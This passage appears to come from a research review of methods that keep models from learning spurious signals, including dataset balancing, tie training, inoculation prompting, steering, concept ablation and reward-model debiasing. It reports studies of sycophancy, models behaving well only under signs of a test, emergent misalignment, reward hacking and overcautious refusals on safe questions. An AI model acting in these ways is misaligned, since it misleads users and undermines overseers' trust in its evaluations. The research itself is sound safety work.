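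Their algorithm looks for the largest set of feature combinations whose joint variation is the same across a few environments. Requiring a single combination to look stable imposes only about one equation per environment, so many combinations can pass. A set of k combinations must satisfy about k² equations per environment but has only about k × d adjustable numbers, where d is the total number of dimensions, so roughly d/k environments are enough to rule it out. A set that retains half of the unwanted dimensions therefore fails after a small number of environments, whatever d is. The algorithm discards the dimensions that fail and repeats the search on the rest with fresh environments, because a combination that looks stable by chance in one group is unlikely to look stable in the next. Eliminating 1,000 unwanted dimensions this way takes about ten rounds.

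IRM and ordinary training still need more environments than there are unwanted dimensions, even with the added randomness. The logarithmic requirement therefore depends on an algorithm that uses the randomness, and real environments may not have it. Groups of raters, for example, share a language and many tastes. Chen and colleagues also mention an algorithm that needs only a constant number of environments in their setting, but they call it extremely brittle because it relies so heavily on the assumed distributions. On images of handwritten digits with added noise, their own algorithm's matching stage would not have extracted features that identify the digit. They instead tested a related method that matches features while also training on the labels, and it needed far fewer environments than IRM.

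### Balancing a single dataset

Text for training a language model does not usually come sorted into environments with known differences. Developers can instead *balance* a single dataset by adding or removing examples until a feature no longer predicts the label. *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) argues for a strict standard, under which no single word in a test of language understanding should predict the label by itself. A film review that contains "amazing" is more likely to be positive, but the paper counts this correlation as spurious because a competent reader also understands "not amazing".

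In one model of bias, whoever assembles the data starts from balanced examples but rejects a share r of those in which a certain word appears with the less expected label. The word then appears with the expected label with probability 1/(2 − r). If r is 10%, the probability is 52.6% instead of 50%. Collecting more data in the same way makes this bias easier to detect but doesn't reduce it.

With two labels, the bias becomes statistically detectable once the observed share exceeds

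1/2 + z/(2√n),

where n is the number of examples that contain the word and z sets how strict the test is. For one word and a 1% risk of a false alarm, z is 2.33, and a share of 52.6% takes about 2,000 examples to detect. Testing 28,000 words with the same overall risk requires a z of about 4.96 and about 8,900 examples for each word. So the cost of watching many features at once also grows roughly with the logarithm of their number. Rare features are the expensive ones. If a word appears in one example out of 1,000, finding 8,900 examples of it takes a dataset of 8.9 million.

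Gardner and colleagues applied the test to the 28,000 words in SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, adjusting it for SNLI's three labels. Many common words failed, including "for", "to" and "near". A language model trained on SNLI had picked up these weak biases. When the researchers showed it single words, it gave a label 8 to 15 percentage points more probability for the 50 words most associated with that label than for the 50 least associated. (Single words are unnatural inputs, so the effect within full sentences may differ.)

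Editing existing examples can remove such biases, but according to the analysis, the edits should change the correct label about half the time. In a dataset of yes-or-no questions, the edits changed the label 43% of the time for the median word, and almost all the word biases disappeared. In a set of film reviews, every edit reversed the label, and the edited reviews were about as biased as the originals.

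Balancing single words does not balance combinations of words. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) illustrates this with four phrases. "Very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each of the four words appears once with each label, so the data are balanced by Gardner and colleagues' standard. A model can still memorise that "very good" is positive, and it will then misjudge "not very good". Developers could balance the pairs too by adding each phrase again with the opposite label, but then the data would contain nothing to learn. The same happens in any dataset if developers balance every combination of words up to the length of the longest text.

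Schwartz and Stanovsky also object to the goal itself. When context is incomplete, people often rely on default assumptions, such as that someone who receives a gift is happy. These assumptions are sometimes wrong, but a model trained on data that balance them away could not use them at all. Schwartz and Stanovsky still accept that balancing can remove some spurious correlations and improve performance on new data.

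The four-phrase example loses all its information because the last step balances the combination that carries the meaning. Developers who want a model to learn from evidence would balance everything except the link between evidence and approval. They can do that only if they know which signal is the intended one.

### Why the data cannot identify the intended signal

A natural idea is to let an algorithm work this out from the training data, on the assumption that the intended signal is the stable one. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, prove that this is impossible in general if the examples do not come with environment labels or other additional information. In their example, two features each point to one of two labels. The first is right 75% of the time and the second 85%, and their errors are independent given the label. Two different histories produce exactly these data:

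- The first feature is right 75% of the time everywhere. The second is right 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in another.
- The second feature is right 85% of the time everywhere. The first is right 80% of the time in one environment and 70% in the other.

If the two environments contribute equally and nobody records which example came from which, the pooled data are identical for both histories. Any algorithm must then give the same answer for both, so it is wrong for one of them. The theorem extends this to any pooled dataset in which the unwanted features are related to the label.

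Lin and colleagues tested the example with coloured images of handwritten digits. In one dataset the shape of the digit was the stable feature, and in the other it was the colour. At test time the unstable feature was right only 10% of the time:

| Training method | Uses environment labels | Test accuracy, shape stable | Test accuracy, colour stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
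| Learning from failures, which emphasises examples that a simpler model gets wrong | No | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL, which infers the environments from a biased model | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

EIIL did well on the first dataset, a common benchmark, because it has a built-in preference that happened to suit the task, so that result alone does not show that EIIL solves the problem. IRM did well on both datasets, with two environments and one unwanted feature, the smallest case that meets the requirement of Rosenfeld and colleagues.

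Developers still have options despite this result, but some of the information they need has to come from outside the pooled examples. Lin and colleagues show that a time or place attached to each example can be enough under certain conditions. For preference data, another source is a person's judgement that two responses are equally good.

### Training on ties

*Tie training*, which adds pairs of equally good responses and picks each winner at random, relies on such judgements. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) developed it in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* for *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Instead of choosing a winner, developers can include each tie twice with opposite labels. The rest of the training stays the same.

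Suppose one response in a tie is more flattering, and the model's weight on flattery gives it a margin of m = 2. When the random label favours the flattering response, the model already prefers it, so training pushes the margin up with a force of only 1/(1 + e²), or about 0.12. When the label favours the other response, training pushes the margin down with a force of about 0.88. The two labels are equally common, so on average the margin shrinks until it reaches zero. The tie doesn't change the weight on quality, because the two responses have the same true value.

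The theory treats the model as a weighted sum of features, only some of which determine true value. It assumes that changing only the other features would not change the raters' preferences, and that the model's margins stay small during training. Ordinary preference pairs can still give weight to an unwanted feature. Preferred responses may have more of it on average, or differences in the feature may correlate with differences in quality, so that the feature gets some of the weight meant for quality. More data of the same kind does not remove this weight.

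Under the theorem, ordinary training "generically" gives unwanted features some weight, which allows exceptions. One important exception is when the two contributions cancel, as they do if the raters' choices follow the logistic formula with true quality as the only input. With unlimited data, training would then put no weight on anything else. The theorem is therefore most relevant when raters make systematic mistakes or when the model's features do not capture quality in the right form.

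Adding ties shrinks the unwanted weights, given a further technical condition. In the simplest case, where unwanted features vary equally in all directions, the remaining fraction of the weight is at most

αλ / (αλ + (1 − α)σ²).

Here α is the share of ordinary pairs, and λ and σ² measure how much the unwanted features vary within ordinary pairs and within ties, respectively. If a quarter of the pairs are ties and the features vary equally in both, the formula gives 75%. If they vary five times as much in the ties, it gives 37.5%. The weights on the unwanted features do not reach zero while any ordinary pairs remain, but under the additive rule for combining signals, they only need to add up to less than the weight on the intended feature.

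A tie imposes one equation, under which the differences between its two responses should cancel out in the model's score. If the more flattering response is also shorter by the same amount in every tie, equal weights on flattery and length satisfy the equation, so the model can keep both weights. Removing the weight on 1,000 independent signals takes at least 1,000 ties that differ in independent ways. Rosenfeld and colleagues found the same linear relationship for environments, which are much harder to collect than pairs of responses.

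Moya and colleagues trained a small neural network on data in which unwanted features predicted the preferred option, then tested it with the correlation reversed. With ordinary training, accuracy stayed at about 25% as they increased the number of training pairs from 2,000 to 128,000. When ties made up a quarter of the data, accuracy rose to about 70%, though ties made little visible difference when there were few training pairs.

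They also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, to choose between hotels. Price, distance and rating were among the attributes that determined which hotel was better. Irrelevant attributes, such as the age of the building and the size of the lobby, were almost perfectly correlated with quality in training. The researchers compared two kinds of ties, one with large differences in the irrelevant attributes and one with small differences:

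| Irrelevant attributes in the test | Ordinary pairs only | With high-contrast ties | With low-contrast ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated with quality, as in training | 92% | 92% | 91% |
| Unrelated to quality | 74% | 83% | 82% |
| Correlation reversed | 64% | 87% | 77% |

Both kinds of ties helped, and performance on examples like those in training barely fell. With the same amount of data, the high-contrast ties helped more when the correlation was reversed, so the gain did not come from extra examples alone. Oddly, the model trained on high-contrast ties did worse with unrelated attributes than with reversed ones. If it had stopped using the attributes, the two scores should be about equal, unless one test was harder. Perhaps the attributes mostly differed together within the ties. Training would then have constrained their combined weight but left individual weights that mattered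 once the attributes varied separately.

### Choosing the ties

The hotel experiment had a formula for true value, so the researchers could tell which hotels were nearly equal. They also knew which attributes were irrelevant and chose ties that differed in them. A developer of a chat assistant has no such formula and doesn't know which attributes are irrelevant. Moya and colleagues suggest rewriting responses along plausible dimensions, such as style and formatting, or combining responses from different prompts when nobody knows what to vary. They regard constructing ties automatically as an open problem, and they have not yet tested the method on natural preference data.

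Later work selects or labels ties to target a particular bias. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) picks ties from a fixed pool by estimating how much each one would reduce the model's reliance on unwanted features, which helps when developers can train on only a limited number. This estimate presumably requires a way to measure that reliance, and so some idea of what the unwanted features are. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) takes pairs that tie on factual accuracy and labels them against the style that usually wins, with a weight chosen to cancel that style's average advantage. It does not remove the leakage that arises when style and accuracy are correlated across pairs, and relies on limited training to keep that leakage small. Random labels are less targeted, but they also work on differences nobody has noticed.

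Both random and targeted labels depend on someone judging correctly that two responses are equally good. The judgement need not be exact, since the ties in the neural network and hotel experiments were approximate. If a judge randomly misses small differences in quality, the random labels will slightly weaken the model's preference for quality, much as faulty edits weaken the intended signal in Alavi's model.

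A consistent bias in the judge does more damage. Suppose a judge likes flattery enough that a flattering opening makes up for one small error. The judge will then rate some flattering responses with the error as equal to plain responses without it. Random labels on these pairs push the model towards scoring both responses equally. As long as the ordinary pairs keep the model sensitive to errors, it can do this only by scoring flattery highly enough to offset the error. Tie training would then teach the model to trade accuracy for flattery at the same rate as the judge. A more careful judge, or one with more time, can correct for the biases of hurried raters, except any that the careful judge shares.

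The responses in a pair must also differ in the signals developers want to rule out. Developers can vary length, tone and agreement with the user within a pair because these belong to the response. Signs of a test usually appear in the prompt, which both responses share. A model that behaves well only when it sees such signs would see them equally with both responses, so training on the tie would not discourage it from using them. Developers would have to vary whether the situation looks like a test, and they cannot always make a training session look like real use.

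## Can an unwanted strategy be excluded inside the model instead of in the data?

Data methods need examples in which the unwanted signal and the target differ, and developers sometimes have none. Every rated session may look like a test, or every patient with a collapsed lung in a set of chest X-rays may have a drainage tube. Filtering or reweighting such examples cannot separate the two signals, and Lin and colleagues proved that the missing information has to come from outside the pooled data. Some of it can come from the model itself, because a network may represent tubes and collapsed lungs as different concepts even though the training labels never distinguish them. Developers who know which concept they want to exclude can then act on it directly.

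Some methods supply the unwanted behaviour during training so that the model does not have to learn it. Others stop the model from using the concept behind that behaviour.

### Explaining away an unwanted signal

Someone who sees wet grass and then learns that a sprinkler was on has less reason to suspect rain. Statisticians call this *explaining away*, and *Anatomy of Post-Training* applies the idea to training. Developers usually train for high reward while penalising the model for moving too far from its starting point. If β is the strength of that penalty, the best possible model gives response y to prompt x with probability

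π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β),

where π₀ is the starting model and r is the reward. Suppose that the reward is a sum of separate contributions from correctness, agreement, a confident tone and so on. Each contribution then multiplies the response's probability by its own factor. Developers can cancel the factor for agreement by subtracting its contribution from the reward. They can also make the starting model agree already, which leaves training with less to add.

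*Inoculation prompting* makes the starting model agree already. During training, developers add an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour, such as "Agree with whatever the user believes", and they remove it when training ends. The instruction makes response y more likely by

A(x, y) = log π₀(y | x, with the instruction) − log π₀(y | x, without it).

Apart from a term that is the same for every response, the reward that remains for the model to learn from is

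r_inoculated(x, y) = r_observed(x, y) − β · A(x, y).

Suppose 80% of the training responses agree with a user's false belief, while the model by itself agrees 10% of the time. With β = 1, the data favour agreeing over disagreeing by 3.58, the difference between the two log odds. An instruction that raises the model's own rate of agreement to 70% reduces this difference to 0.54. Raising the rate to 95% makes the difference −1.56, so training pushes the model to agree less than it does under the instruction.

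The formula describes what the model learns while the instruction is present. It assumes that the same change carries over to ordinary prompts, but training data that always contain the instruction cannot show that it does.

The other methods in *Anatomy of Post-Training* remove the same contribution in different places. *Preventative steering* adds a fixed vector to the model's activations during training, so that the vector, rather than an instruction, produces the unwanted behaviour. Reward shaping subtracts a concept score from the reward, and data filtering drops the examples that the concept explains.

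In training on preference pairs, an instruction or vector that already favours the winning response adds to its margin over the losing one. The larger margin shrinks the gradient, as in gradient starvation. But the gradient shrinks for everything that distinguishes the two responses, so if the winner is always both more accurate and more agreeable, the model will also learn accuracy more slowly.

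The researchers tested these methods on traits they had planted in a model. They rewrote 5% of the examples in two stages of training to teach Llama-3.1-8B a trait such as overconfidence, cheerfulness or a tendency to bring up goblins. The model trained on goblins then mentioned them in half of its answers to one set of test questions. Inoculation, steering and reward shaping all substantially reduced the planted traits. Filtering out individual words worked less well for diffuse traits such as cheerfulness.

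Results were less uniform on a problem that nobody had introduced deliberately. A widely used preference dataset rewarded some compliance with harmful requests. Across four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, reward shaping was the only method that fairly consistently made the models refuse more harmful requests without also refusing more harmless ones. Inoculation prompting often produced no improvement.

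### Prompting and steering are not interchangeable

To compare the two ways of supplying a trait, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, trained the chat model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on malicious answers to ordinary questions. Their steering vector was the average difference between the model's activations on malicious and non-malicious answers. They adjusted both methods until the model still learned about half of a harmless habit, writing in capital letters, from a version of the same data. Another model scored maliciousness from 0 to 100:

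| | No defence | Inoculation prompting | Preventative steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maliciousness after training | 91.7 | 31.6 | 33.3 |
| Change in an already malicious model, compared with no defence | – | −0.7 | −61.0 |
| Average loss on the malicious answers before training | 3.70 | 3.36 | 3.97 |
| Responses in capitals | 99.4% | 54.8% | 50.8% |

Both methods prevented most of the new maliciousness, but only steering removed much of what was already there. (The inoculation runs rotated three prompts. A single fixed prompt prevented more and removed a little existing maliciousness, though still far less than steering.)

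The losses suggest why. If a prompt or vector explains the malicious answers, it should make them more predictable and so lower the model's loss. The prompts did lower the loss. The vector lowered it only at low strengths, yet its protection kept improving as the strength increased, with maliciousness falling from 63.3 at a strength of 1 to 2.8 at a strength of 9. At the higher strengths, the vector supplies more of the trait than the data contain, so training moves the model in the opposite direction, as it does with the 95% instruction in the example above. Grant and colleagues measured this reversal directly, but found that it accounts for only part of the protection.

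Protection depends on the content of the prompt or vector. With random vectors or neutral prompts, the model acquired at least 95% as much maliciousness as it did without any defence. Settings strong enough to prevent nearly all of the maliciousness also stopped the model from learning the desired behaviour of writing in capitals.

### Side effects of inoculation

An inoculation prompt adds a new signal to every training example. *Don't Inoculate Everything*, by Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, gives the example of training responses that are all in French and all in capital letters. The developers want the model to learn the French but not the capitals, so they add an inoculation prompt that tells it to write in capitals. Nothing in the data then shows that the model should keep writing in French, or stop using capitals, when the prompt is absent.

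As a result, the wanted trait becomes weaker under ordinary prompts, and the unwanted one can reappear under prompts that resemble the instruction. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) found in *Inoculation Adapters* that even a prompt that negates the instruction can bring the behaviour back. Testing can also make inoculation look more effective than it is. In the experiments by Grant and colleagues, most of the maliciousness that remained after training disappeared when the test used a different system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation), so a developer who tested only with that prompt would have missed most of it.

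Dymkiewicz and colleagues reduced both effects by adding examples in which the signals do not occur together. They paired responses known to be free of the unwanted trait with varied prompts, including some that forbid the trait. These pairs made up 5% of the distinct examples and were repeated until they filled 25% of the training data. Across five pairs of traits, this reduced the unwanted behaviour under unrelated or similar prompts to the level of a model trained only on clean examples.

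The remedy depends on identifying the contaminated examples. When some were misclassified as clean and given ordinary prompts, the unwanted trait returned as part of the model's default behaviour. Inoculating clean examples did little harm, so developers should inoculate every example they are unsure about.

Inoculation prompting also requires a model that can and will show the behaviour on request. Riché and colleagues tested three cases that don't meet this requirement: a cipher the model had never learned, hate speech that a safety-trained model refuses to write, and sycophancy in a model that follows instructions unreliably. Prompting was among the weakest methods here, while steering worked in two of the three cases.

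Their alternative worked in all three. They first train an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights, to produce the unwanted behaviour. They then keep it attached, with its weights fixed, while a second adapter learns the real task, and remove it afterwards. Across nine set-ups, this family of methods gave the best observed trade-offs between suppressing the unwanted trait and keeping the wanted one, although the uncertainty was large. Versions that kept more of the wanted trait generally suppressed less of the unwanted one.

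### Removing a concept during training

*Concept ablation fine-tuning* removes the concept during training instead of supplying it. *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* (kh4dien, Casademunt and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. Developers first look for directions in the model's activations that correspond to unwanted concepts. They can fine-tune a copy of the model as usual and find the main directions in which its activations have changed, or they can use the features of a sparse autoencoder. They inspect the text that activates each direction most strongly and choose which directions to exclude. They then fine-tune the original model while removing those directions from its activations and from the training signal that passes back through them. After training, the model runs normally, without the directions being removed.

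The researchers applied this method to *emergent misalignment*, in which a model trained to write insecure code also starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. They removed directions that responded to text about crime, violence or secrets. Harmful answers became 18 times rarer in one model and six times rarer in another, and both models could still write insecure code. Training on fewer examples did not have the same effect, so the improvement did not come simply from the models learning less.

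They also tested cues present in 100% of the training data. In one task the model had to choose the grammatically correct pronoun, which in training always matched a stereotype about the person's profession. In others it saw two questions at once and had to ignore one of them. The test data reversed the cue, and in some of these tasks removing the unwanted concepts raised accuracy from near 0% to near 100%. The method failed when the model had to distinguish a question about subject–verb agreement from one about pronouns, because the researchers could not isolate the two grammatical concepts. Concept ablation also performed worse on average than the best methods in the comparison by Riché and colleagues.

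The effect of removal depends on whether it happens during training or afterwards. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Learning from Negative Examples*, identified four autoencoder features that were active when a small model wrote insecure code. Setting them to zero while the model was in use had no effect, and 88% of its outputs still contained the insecure patterns. Fine-tuning the model with the same features set to zero brought the rate down to 0%. Enkhbayar's explanation is that other parts of the network can compensate for a few missing features (representational redundancy), whereas fine-tuning changes the weights themselves. The result is only suggestive, because the experiment did not include the same fine-tuning with the features left intact, and the additional training alone may explain part of the drop.

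### When a removed concept returns

*Intentionally designing the future of AI*, an essay by Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, gives the example of a model trained on mathematical solutions written in pirate-speak. Developers who want the model to learn only the mathematics might delete the directions that correspond to pirate-speak from the gradient, the signal that determines how training changes the weights. The essay argues that this eventually fails if fitting the data requires the concept, because the model comes to express it in some other way.

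Grant and colleagues ran nearly the same test with malicious answers. Deleting the gradient's component along the maliciousness direction at every layer left the model almost as malicious as before (a score of 89.6 compared with 90.0). Forcing that component to point away from maliciousness reduced the score to 0.5, but the model became incoherent if this continued for more than one pass through the data.

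Goodfire's essay names concept ablation among its inspirations, so the objection does not cover every internal method. Concept ablation removes the concept from the activations as well as from the gradient. Fel and colleagues worked out what should happen in that case, using a simple linear model. An encoder turns the input into activations, a fixed filter deletes the direction that encodes an unwanted feature u, and a final layer computes the answer from whatever is left. Gradient descent then changes the way the encoder represents u at the rate

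−w · E[δ · u],

where w is the part of the final layer's weights that the filter lets through, δ is the model's error on an example, and E is the average over examples. The deleted direction never changes. A new encoding of u grows along w, which the final layer already uses to read the intended features. Just after the deletion, its speed is proportional to β_u, the weight that u has in the best linear prediction of the target.

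So a deleted concept returns if it helps to predict the target better than the remaining features can. Agreement with a rater helps if the rater is sometimes wrong, because it predicts approvals that correctness misses. If the rater is never wrong, agreement adds nothing once the model has learned to be correct, although it can still return earlier in training, while the model is making errors that agreement would fix. This may be why concept ablation did well in the original experiments, since a model does not need a concept of violence to write insecure code, or a stereotype to choose a pronoun by grammar.

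But if a confident tone predicts the same approvals as agreement, a model that relies on tone makes few errors that agreement would correct. By the formula, there is then little pressure for the deleted concept of agreement to return. Developers who check only whether it has returned would conclude that the deletion worked, even though the model has adopted another unwanted strategy.

A concept that returns is harder to remove the second time, because its new encoding shares a direction with the intended features. In a small simulated network, deleting the concept again soon after it returned cut accuracy to about 50%, although an accuracy of 65.2% was possible without the concept.

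In larger networks, Fel and colleagues observed that the concept moved to a new direction, disappeared from the layer, or remained in a form that a simple linear probe could not read. A probe retrained on the current model can usually find a concept that has moved, and a more flexible probe can detect the non-linear form. None of these outcomes requires an intention to hide, because gradient descent strengthens whatever reduces the error and the constraint covers only part of the network's representation.

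### Penalising reliance

Deleting a concept can also remove something the model needs. For example, an assistant has to recognise a user's false belief to correct it. Fel and colleagues therefore distinguish *reliance* on a concept, where changing the concept changes the answer, from its *expression*, where the concept is present in the activations or the output.

A reliance penalty leaves the concept available but discourages the model from basing its answer on it. In its simplest form, training minimises

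task loss + λ · E[(∇s(z) · v)²],

where s(z) is the model's score for an answer given its activations z, and v is the concept's direction. The term ∇s(z) · v measures how fast the score changes as the activations move along v, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If a bird classifier's score is 2 × bird + 3 × background, the penalty for relying on the background is 9λ. It reaches zero when the weight on the background does, however clearly the activations still show the background.

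Fel and colleagues tested the penalty on *Waterbirds*, a benchmark with pictures like those in Alavi's bird experiment. In their version, the background matched the type of bird in all 2,066 training images. An ordinary network scored 51.6% on its worst combination of bird and background. With various forms of the penalty on its last layer, it scored between 93% and 97.7%, close to the score of a network trained on balanced images.

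The researchers showed the model 64 birds on both backgrounds, which provided the information that the labels lacked. They computed the direction v as the average difference in activations between the two versions. They did not need to label the type of bird in these pairs, but they did need to know that the background was the problem. Someone who can make such pairs could also label them and add them to the training data, so Waterbirds is a case where the penalty works but simpler remedies exist.

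Goodfire's objection also applies here if the penalised direction stays fixed, because the background's encoding moved away from the fixed direction during training. Recomputing the direction every 50 steps tracked this movement and raised accuracy on the worst combination from about 85% to 95%. The choice of direction also matters. In a test with fixed activations, penalising the average difference between backgrounds gave about 90% accuracy, while penalising the direction that a probe used to detect the background gave about 80%. The direction that best detects a concept may differ from the one along which activations change when the concept does.

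Some versions of the penalty multiply the score's sensitivity by the strength of the concept in the activations. A network can lower these penalties by no longer using the background or by no longer representing it. With the most accurate versions on the last layer, even a new probe could not detect the background, so penalising reliance on a concept can also erase it. Applying the penalties to a middle layer gave somewhat lower accuracy, between 85.9% and 93.8%, and the original probe could still detect the background.

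An *expression penalty* instead lowers the reward when a probe finds the unwanted concept in what the model produces. Fel and colleagues used one against harmful answers, with a reward made up only of the probe's score and a penalty for drifting from the original model. Mistral-7B's harmfulness fell from 0.70 to 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. However, the proportion of a set of safe questions that it answered also fell, from 98% to 80%, and longer training produced moralising passages and repeated refusals. Such responses score well because they contain little harm, and nothing else in the reward favoured useful answers. Fel and colleagues also applied a reliance penalty to sycophancy and an expression penalty to reward hacking.

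### Signals that nobody has named

All these methods need a description of the unwanted concept, though not always in words:

| Method | What developers have to supply |
|---|---|
| Data filtering | A classifier that recognises the concept in training examples |
| Inoculation prompting | An instruction that brings out the behaviour |
| Inoculation adapters | Examples of the behaviour |
| Preventative steering | Examples with and without the behaviour |
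| Reward shaping and expression penalties | A score for the concept |
| Concept ablation | A judgement about which directions in the activations are unwanted |
| Reliance penalties | Examples with and without the concept, or a judgement about directions |

Subtracting one concept's contribution in the formula for explaining away leaves the others in the sum, and the model still earns reward for them. Concept ablation has the same limitation. As kh4dien and colleagues point out, it stops the model from using certain concepts but does not determine what the model learns instead, which could be another unwanted generalisation that nobody anticipated.

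The formula assumes that concepts are independent, but related concepts often are not. *Anatomy of Post-Training* describes attempts to reduce one of five formatting habits at a time: bold text, emojis, tables, horizontal lines and em dashes. Targeting one usually reduced the others too. A linear probe trained to detect bold text, for example, can respond to heavy formatting in general. This spillover helps when the related habits are also unwanted, because one intervention can then cover signals that nobody listed. It can also suppress something developers want to keep. Methods based on autoencoder features were more selective but reduced formatting less overall.

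Narrow behaviours were harder to isolate. The same researchers tried to stop a model from learning four behaviours that appeared only with certain kinds of prompt, such as inventing web links in answers about sensitive topics. The best intervention reduced all four on average, but only the reduction in invented links was statistically significant.

Fel and colleagues tried to automate the naming, using chest X-rays in which a drainage tube always accompanied a collapsed lung. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations of a medical image model and kept the 120 features that best separated patients with a collapsed lung from those without. A language model then rated how likely each feature was to represent something other than evidence of the disease. Although it hadn't been told about drainage tubes, it picked out features for them, and also for heart-monitor leads, image borders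 and text printed on the images.

The researchers penalised reliance on a group of directions derived from these features. Models had scored 33.3% on the worst combination of disease and tube after ordinary training, and 56.0% after training on balanced data. Several versions of the penalty matched or exceeded 56.0%. Penalising eight directions worked better than penalising one, perhaps because tubes vary in position or because several unwanted signals were present.

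The procedure still used some data in which disease and tubes did not always occur together. The directions came from 600 X-rays that the researchers had balanced for disease and tubes, although they did not give the language model the tube labels. They also chose the number of directions and the strength of the penalty by checking accuracy on a smaller set with all four combinations of disease and tubes. A developer whose every example contains the unwanted signal would have neither set. The developer could still use the language model to identify features to exclude, but would have no direct way to check whether excluding them had worked.

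## Does training against sycophancy remove it or move the pressure to another bias?

Raters tend to prefer responses that agree with the user, but other features also affect their choices. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2024) measured how much each feature matters, using 15,000 pairs of responses from a public dataset of human preferences. GPT-4 compared the two responses in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and whether the response matched the user's beliefs. A logistic regression then predicted the raters' choices from these features. It was right on 71.3% of held-out pairs, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

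Matching the user's beliefs had the largest effect in the main analysis, ahead of an authoritative tone, empathy, relevance and truthfulness. It remained among the most predictive features, though not always the first, when the researchers varied the analysis. The strongest features changed a response's chance of being preferred by about 6 percentage points, other things being equal. A signal that is right 56% of the time has a salience of 0.24, so agreement and truthfulness are two of many weak signals in these data.

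Other features of a response can also outweigh agreement with the user. Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and compared possible responses to a user who believed them. The reward model behind Claude 2, an assistant that Anthropic released in 2023, scored a convincing endorsement of the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that also explained the error usually scored above the endorsement, but for the hardest misconceptions the endorsement still scored higher 45% of the time.

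Stronger optimisation against this reward model did not increase every kind of sycophancy. When the researchers used its scores to pick the best of up to 32 responses, the chosen responses were less likely to repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem, but this behaviour became more common during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the results are mixed because sycophancy is only one of several features that raise the reward model's score.

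### Biases in newer reward models

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, including the one then leading a standard leaderboard. They measured sycophancy only on questions where a reward model scored the correct answer highest when the user gave no opinion. When the user then suggested a wrong answer, the reward models favored that answer in 24% to 63% of cases. The model that accepted the most correct suggestions (99.6%) also accepted 58% of the wrong ones.

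The same reward models penalised expressions of uncertainty. Their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when a correct answer began with an admission of doubt. They also gave higher scores to answers in certain positions in a list, and slightly higher scores to answers in the writing styles of particular language models.

The oldest of the five reward models favoured long answers. The developers of several newer ones had curated the training data to remove that preference, but these models had the opposite bias and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

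Fein and colleagues tried to correct these biases by deleting a direction from the reward model's activations. This reduced the biases about length, uncertainty and position, and lowered average benchmark accuracy by less than one point. The method did not work for sycophancy, because they could not reduce agreement with mistaken users without making something else worse, such as agreement with users who were right. Users are often right, so agreement is partly a sign of a good answer.

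### What removing one bias can do

Suppose that developers do manage to remove one bias from a reward. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, analysed what can happen to a model trained on the corrected reward. They start from a list of features, such as length, confidence and agreement, and a fixed collection of responses, the *audit set*. The reward's *linear reliance* on the features is the set of weights with which a weighted sum of them comes closest to the reward on the audit set:

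g = (E[ΦΦᵀ])⁻¹ E[Φr],

where Φ is the list of features, r is the reward and E is the average over the audit set. To remove the bias towards feature i, developers subtract its contribution:

r′ = r − gᵢφᵢ.

After this correction, reliance on feature i is exactly zero on the audit set, and reliance on every other feature is unchanged. If the reward and the list stay fixed, removing several biases one at a time, in any order, gives the same result as removing them together. This no longer holds if developers re-estimate the features' directions after each change or mix different kinds of correction.

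The correction depends heavily on what the list contains. Suppose that the reward is q + 0.5a, where q is the quality of a response and a is its agreement with the user. Both have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.3 because users are often right. If the list contains both, the estimated reliance on agreement is 0.5, and subtracting 0.5a leaves q. If the list contains only agreement, the calculation attributes part of the effect of quality to agreement, and the estimate is 0.8. Subtracting 0.8a leaves q − 0.3a, so when two responses are equally good, the corrected reward is higher for the one that agrees less with the user.

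Even a correction that is exact on the audit set can have side effects, because the trained model produces responses of its own. Suppose that the reward is a weighted sum of features, and that the features follow normal distributions across the starting model's responses. If β is again the strength of the penalty for moving away from that model, removing feature i changes the trained model's average on any other feature j by

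Δⱼ = −gᵢ · Cov(φᵢ, φⱼ) / β,

where the covariance is taken over the starting model's responses. A reward for agreement also encourages whatever tends to accompany agreement in those responses, and this encouragement ends when developers remove the reward.

The table applies the formula to agreement, with gᵢ and β both equal to 1. The first two columns give the correlation of agreement with a confident tone and with true quality in the starting model's responses. The numbers come from the constructions that Lamparth and colleagues use in their proof, with agreement and tone as illustrative names:

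| Correlation with confident tone | Correlation with quality | Change in confident tone | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful removal |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Bias substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No effect |

Here, "bias substitution" means any case in which another unwanted feature changes and quality does not improve, even if that feature decreases, as the confident tone does in the table. The confident tone would increase only if agreement and confidence were negatively correlated in the starting model's responses. With a correlation of −0.5, removing the reward for agreement would raise the confident tone by 0.5.

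In that case, the reward for agreement had been suppressing the confident tone. The reward's direct weight on tone does not change, so the effect resembles the loss of accidental support in Alavi's model more than a growing reliance on tone. The distinction may not matter much to users, since the assistant sounds more confident either way.

### Why a fixed set of responses cannot identify the outcome

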